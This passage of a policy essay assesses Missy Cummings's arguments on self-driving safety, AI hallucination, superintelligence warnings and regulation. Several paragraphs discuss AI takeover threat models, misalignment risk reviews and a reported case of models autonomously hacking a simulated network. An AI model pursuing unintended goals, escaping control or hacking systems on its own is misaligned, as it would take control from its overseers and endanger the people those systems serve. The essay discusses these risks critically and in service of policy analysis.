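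The safety figures are good. Teoh and colleagues found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) cites Waymo's peer-reviewed research on more than 220 million miles, which found 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's estimate of 841 fewer injury crashes over the 271 million miles it had reached by September. That implies roughly 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers over the same distance.

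People fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so any comparison between Waymo and human drivers has to correct for the missing crashes. Waymo's published studies have added an estimate of these crashes to the human total, while Teoh and colleagues removed minor incidents from Waymo's total. The two methods could easily have produced different results, so their close agreement on injuries (82% and 81%) is a good reason to believe the result.

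There are still reasons for caution. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty, so fewer people were there to get hurt. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but slightly more in Austin, where the sample was small. It had no fatal crashes in that study, but human drivers would have had only about one in the same number of miles. In January, Zipper (2026) argued in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* that the question was still open. Evidence since then makes that view hard to maintain, at least for injuries in the places where Waymo operates.

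Rare situations remain a problem for self-driving cars, as Cummings would expect. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars, by then in 15 American cities, kept meeting situations they weren't prepared for. In late 2025 Waymo had to recall its software because the cars kept driving around stopped school buses, which is illegal since children may be crossing. A fault like this may not cause a crash until a child steps into the road, so the average crash rate can stay low despite it.

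Cummings mainly replies that true self-driving cars don't exist. Every company relies on remote staff, she writes, so "all self-driving is human-assisted driving" and any claim that AI drives better than people is false. She is right that Waymo's figures describe cars and staff together. But judging by her own research on drones, the staff are unlikely to prevent many crashes directly, because network delay adds to human reaction time. When a child runs into the road, the car has to brake by itself. Remote workers may prevent some crashes earlier, by guiding a car out of a situation it can't handle, and counting how often they do so would help settle the matter. Even if they do it often, her reply would change only who gets the credit, not how safe passengers and pedestrians are.

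### From cars to language models

Cummings's claim that self-driving cars and language models work on the same principles is partly true. Both rely on neural networks, and both are brittle. But Cummings herself writes in the weapons paper that self-driving cars don't contain generative AI, "at least for now". She also describes them as end-to-end systems, in which one learned model turns raw sensor data directly into steering and braking. Cruise's explanation of the bus crash doesn't fit that description, since Cruise described a separate model of the bus and a step that rejected the lidar data.

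The two kinds of hallucination also differ in how engineers can catch them. When a car misreads a real street and sees a phantom obstacle, data from another sensor can expose the error. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that reports of phantom objects particularly concern Tesla's driver assistance, which relies on cameras. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls multiple kinds of sensor "indispensable". A language model that invents a court case has no second source to check against, unless someone connects it to a database and makes it check. The frequency of phantom braking is therefore almost useless for predicting how often a chatbot will make things up.

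Waymo's record also weakens the argument that an AI system is unsafe because it doesn't understand what it is doing. Even if Cummings is right that Waymo's cars understand nothing, they injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Waymo achieved this with a limited service area, several kinds of sensor, years of testing on real streets and staff on call. A hospital that connects a general-purpose chatbot to its patient records may have none of these. This difference supports her demand for testing and limits on use much more than it supports her theory of what neural networks can never do.

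Of Cummings's work on self-driving cars, her work on overtrust applies best to other AI systems, because it is about people. A doctor who signs off on a chatbot's summary is like the driver of a Ford in hands-free mode, because both are responsible for catching rare mistakes. Overtrust matters less for a Waymo passenger, who doesn't have to supervise anything.

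## Her case against superintelligence warnings, and the regulation she wants

Cummings worried less about superintelligence than about people once again putting too much faith in unfinished technology. Knight (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence and Human Stupidity*, a Wired newsletter, contrasted her with AI experts who thought the technology might become too clever and willful. She expected people everywhere to start writing code with generative tools and a new profession to grow up around finding the bad code, and said she would have "job security for life."

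Cummings's objections to superintelligence warnings are brief and scattered across essays and interviews. She says the warnings misdescribe AI, hinder informed regulation, and benefit the companies that repeat them, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

### "Chicken Littles"

In her 2023 essay for IEEE Spectrum, Cummings complained about the influence of "Chicken Littles who claim machines have achieved the ability to outsmart humans". The best-known warning of that year, the Future of Life Institute's letter, was instead about minds that "might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", as Brookings quotes it. A car that misjudges a bus in 2023 is good evidence against the claim that machines have already overtaken people, but weak evidence about what they may eventually do.

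People who warn about superintelligence generally argue that AI models become more capable every year, and that developers can't reliably make them pursue the intended goals. Once models do much of the work of building their successors, they say, progress could become too fast for anyone to check. A system with the wrong goals might then be good enough at planning, persuasion and hacking that nobody could stop it.

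Neither the 2023 essay nor the 2025 weapons paper answers this argument. Cummings comes closest in the essay, where she says a language model can't learn about a new phenomenon until the phenomenon is common enough to appear in its training data. If that were a general limit on what such models can discover, they could not become superintelligent, but the mathematical proofs of 2026 are hard to reconcile with such a limit. Dario Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models could hardly program four years earlier and now produce most of the leading AI companies' code. He runs Anthropic and has an interest in saying so, but his account suggests that models have already begun to help build their successors.

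In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing goals their developers didn't intend). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to be more dangerous. That supports Cummings's low opinion of present systems, but it is no reason to expect later ones to be safe.

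Then in December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. Nobody was defending the network, and the models' safeguards were off. Even so, the result shows why unreliability protects people less than Cummings's argument implies. Although a drone is useless if it is wrong one time in ten, a hacker who fails nine times in ten can keep trying until an attempt works.

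Her research also supports one step of the argument she dismisses. If operators stop checking automation once it works fairly well, they might hand over control of something important without a machine having to seize it.

### Do the warnings crowd out other rules?

Many critics of the 2023 letters said that talk of extinction would distract the public from harms AI was already causing. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a foreign-policy institute, made the more modest point that AI "doesn't require superintelligence to pose important policy challenges", and gave disinformation as an example. People can accept that and still worry about extinction. The distraction argument holds only if worrying about extinction makes people worry less about current harms.

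Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in all. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

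That is strong evidence against the popular version of the argument. Cummings's version is harder to test because it concerns who advises the government. In the essay, she says that industry and the "Chicken Littles" dominate discussions in which everyone should have technical competence. An agency with five engineers has to divide them between two jobs, even though a person can hold two worries at once. We can learn little about how agencies make that choice from a survey in which people read a few headlines.

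At least one example counts against her argument that warnings about extreme risks distract from present ones. California took Waymo's robotaxis off its freeways in November 2026, in the middle of the debate about slowing AI down. The state used its authority over a particular machine, much as she recommends. A better test would be to count the engineers governments hire to evaluate AI and see whether work on extreme risks takes them away from cars and hospitals.

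### "The biggest grift"

Cummings was suspicious of the companies' motives well before 2026. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate that companies like his should need a license to work on advanced AI. Cummings told Knight that week that there was a significant risk of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. At NHTSA she had heard more than once that the agency must be extremely cautious because it didn't want to "move markets". Her response was "If a market moves, so be it." Her example shows an agency afraid to act, though, rather than companies using rules to keep out rivals, which was the main suspicion about Altman's proposal.

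She went further in her September 2026 radio interview, when Anthropic and OpenAI were talking about a slowdown. According to Chicago's Morning Answer, she said the technology doesn't do what the companies claim and that they are looking for a government handout. The station's summary has no details about the handout.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a similar accusation in October 2025, when he said Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Fortune, 2026). But he and Cummings want opposite remedies. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks thinks product liability should discipline AI companies and they shouldn't need official approval. Liability makes a company pay after its product has hurt someone, whereas Cummings wants permits beforehand. Her view is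 closer to that of Noah (2026), who in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

Amodei's proposals of November 2026 give the accusation something to be tested on. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) lists them from a report by Axios:

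- mandatory risk assessments and independent audits, with evaluators working inside the companies
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps develop the next one
- government power to block training or releases.

In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) took such appeals as an admission that the companies don't trust themselves to control what they are making. Sacks again called the plan regulatory capture. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that the companies might just want to "cement their market position and block new competitors".

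The suspicion is most reasonable for the audits, since a large company can absorb the cost more easily than a small one. The waiting period would hurt the fastest developers most, including Anthropic, although a rule that delayed everyone equally could also preserve its lead. If Anthropic were only after an advantage, it would be odd for it to want the government to have the power to stop Anthropic's own training. None of the proposals is a handout, but a company can ask for rules in public and look for money elsewhere.

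A dispute earlier in the year gives better evidence about motive, because Anthropic's position had a downside for the company. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Amodei refused to let the military use Claude, the company's model, for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Trump administration then ordered government agencies to stop using Claude and called the company a supply chain risk.

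Amodei defended his refusal by saying that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Cummings had argued nearly the same thing at a conference three months earlier, but she gave him no credit for it. "He caused this mess," she said, because Anthropic had been the leading source of "ridiculous hype". She put half the blame on that hype and half on the Department of War, for firing people who would have advised it against stupid uses of technology. Anthropic gained customers from the dispute, and Claude overtook ChatGPT in American phone downloads for the first time. Still, a company that only wanted government money would be unlikely to start such a dispute.

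Some of the people who gave the warnings had no AI company. Brookings notes that the physicist Stephen Hawking raised the concern in 2014 with AI researchers including Max Tegmark, the year before OpenAI was founded. Tegmark helped start the Future of Life Institute, so he had a cause to promote, though not a product. A speaker's motive can't settle whether a warning is true, but it does give governments a reason to have outsiders check what the companies say about their own models.

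The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes a version of the complaint that doesn't depend on anyone being dishonest. It argues that AI's promoters and the people who warn of existential risk both help prop up a vision of AI "with supreme capabilities". Even a sincere warning can make a product sound impressive. This argument is easier to defend than the charge of a grift, but it leaves open whether the capabilities are real.

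### Permits, test ranges and people who understand them

Cummings's own proposals start with staffing, because she says American agencies at every level lack people who understand AI well enough to oversee it. In the essay she recommends offering better pay and bonuses, placing officials in university labs, rewarding professors who serve in government, and giving scholarships to undergraduates who promise to work there for a few years after graduating. She also wants free college classes on AI for the public. In 2023 she was creating a course at George Mason for policymakers and looking for ways to train people to investigate accidents involving AI.

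She says recruiting competent advisers "can be easily done", which is optimistic when AI companies want them too. A government can also hire these advisers and then fire them, as her complaint about the Department of War suggests. They would need some protection from dismissal as well as better pay.

Competent agencies would set operating limits and issue permits. A robotaxi, for example, might be limited to certain streets, speeds and weather. A general-purpose chatbot is harder to limit because the same model can write a birthday poem and summarize a patient's history. A permit would make more sense for a hospital's use of the model than for the model itself.

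Before a permit comes testing, and she thinks generative AI has had far too little. The weapons paper compares how many years three technologies spent in development and use, up to 2025:

| | Military development | Military use | Commercial development | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | 30 | 30 | 8 | 19 |
| Self-driving cars | 4 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Generative AI | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Cummings says military drones developed slowly because the armed forces had to show that the drones were safe for other aircraft and for people on the ground. The military could also tolerate early failures, which later helped commercial drone makers. Self-driving cars had only four years of military development, through competitions run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and generative AI had none. She argues that companies now leave much of the testing to the public.

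Some of her dates are doubtful. She counts the Predator's 1995 deployment as the first military use of modern drones, but the United States had flown reconnaissance drones over Vietnam in the 1960s and Navy drones in the 1991 Gulf War. She also dates Waymo's first limited commercial service to 2015, three years before it launched its paid robotaxi service. Correcting these dates would narrow the gap in preparation time between drones and cars, though generative AI would still have had the least.

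Years are a poor measure of safety. Waymo built its good safety record on years of testing on real streets, with almost no military development, so the military doesn't have to do the testing.

She concedes the strongest part of the usual objection that limits hurt innovation. Nobody knew how common phantom braking was until cars were on public roads, and she thinks it is probably impossible to make generative AI ready for weapons through simulation alone. But states that allow self-driving cars have accepted some danger to the public in return for progress, and she says no one can justify that trade-off for a weapon.

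Cummings instead proposes a well-funded national program to study hallucinations in all neural networks and build models that predict when they are likely and how large the error will be. She also wants a new science of testing and certification, including physical test ranges where developers could expose a system to rare situations under controlled conditions. She admits the ranges would be very expensive and suggests that government and industry share the cost.

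The parts depend on each other more than she explains. If a system makes a dangerous error with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no errors in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. It therefore takes about 3/p error-free trials to be 95% confident that the error rate is below p. A limit of one error in 10,000 would require about 30,000 trials without a failure, in conditions like those of real combat. No test range could easily manage that for every kind of mission. If researchers could predict which conditions cause hallucinations, they could concentrate the trials there.

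### A ban on one use, but no pause

Cummings wants governments to prohibit generative AI that would "control, direct, guide or govern any weapon" until researchers can model and predict hallucinations. She adds later in the paper that developers must have access to real-world test facilities. She doesn't say how accurate the predictions must be, so supporters and opponents could disagree indefinitely about whether to end the ban.

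Companies have already moved toward the uses Cummings would forbid. Anduril, a defense company, announced a partnership with OpenAI to detect and respond to threats from the air. She notes that OpenAI soon afterward cut off a customer who had connected ChatGPT to a gun that obeyed spoken commands.

The Pentagon prefers a graded approach. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that the Pentagon is developing procedures for different levels of autonomy, depending on the risk. The dispute with Anthropic followed a debate about missile defense. That is probably the best case for a graded approach, because a weapon that intercepts missiles over an empty ocean endangers fewer civilians than one that picks targets in a city. Cummings's ban would apply equally to both. But a graded system needs people who can judge the risk, and she doubts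 the military still has enough of them.

The ban's scope is also unclear. The paper rules out generative AI in weapons even as an assistive tool, because a supervisor under time pressure couldn't catch its mistakes. But when asked about military uses in the March 2026 interview, Cummings thought Claude might already have helped plan strikes. "You can use them to do these things," she said, as long as people "verify, verify, verify". The two statements are compatible only if planners have time to check. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who also thinks hallucinations make generative AI doubtful for military use, calls the distinction between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons superficial in practice. Automation bias is a good reason to agree with Khlaaf, since an officer who approves every recommendation adds very little. A rule based on how much time people have to check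 would be clearer than one based on whether a person is formally in charge.

This ban is consistent with Cummings's 2023 statement that it was irresponsible to call for a pause on AI. She would stop certain uses while research continued, and the ban could never end without that research.

Her moratorium becomes too broad when she extends it to every safety-critical system, because her definition includes systems that do harm only indirectly. Her paper mentions a lawsuit that blames a chatbot for a suicide. By that definition, an ordinary chatbot is safety-critical whenever a desperate person confides in it, so the moratorium would cover ChatGPT. That comes close to the general ban she rejected. She could avoid this by limiting the moratorium to systems deployed for dangerous tasks, such as prescribing drugs or steering a vehicle.

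Read that way, her program has much in common with Amodei's, despite what she thinks of him. Both would have outsiders test AI and let the government block it. Cummings would regulate a system when someone puts it to a dangerous use, while Amodei would also regulate the training of the model. Her approach suits robotaxi companies and hospitals, because regulators can find them and revoke their permits. It would do little to stop criminals who use a capable model to break into a hospital's network, because they wouldn't apply for a permit.
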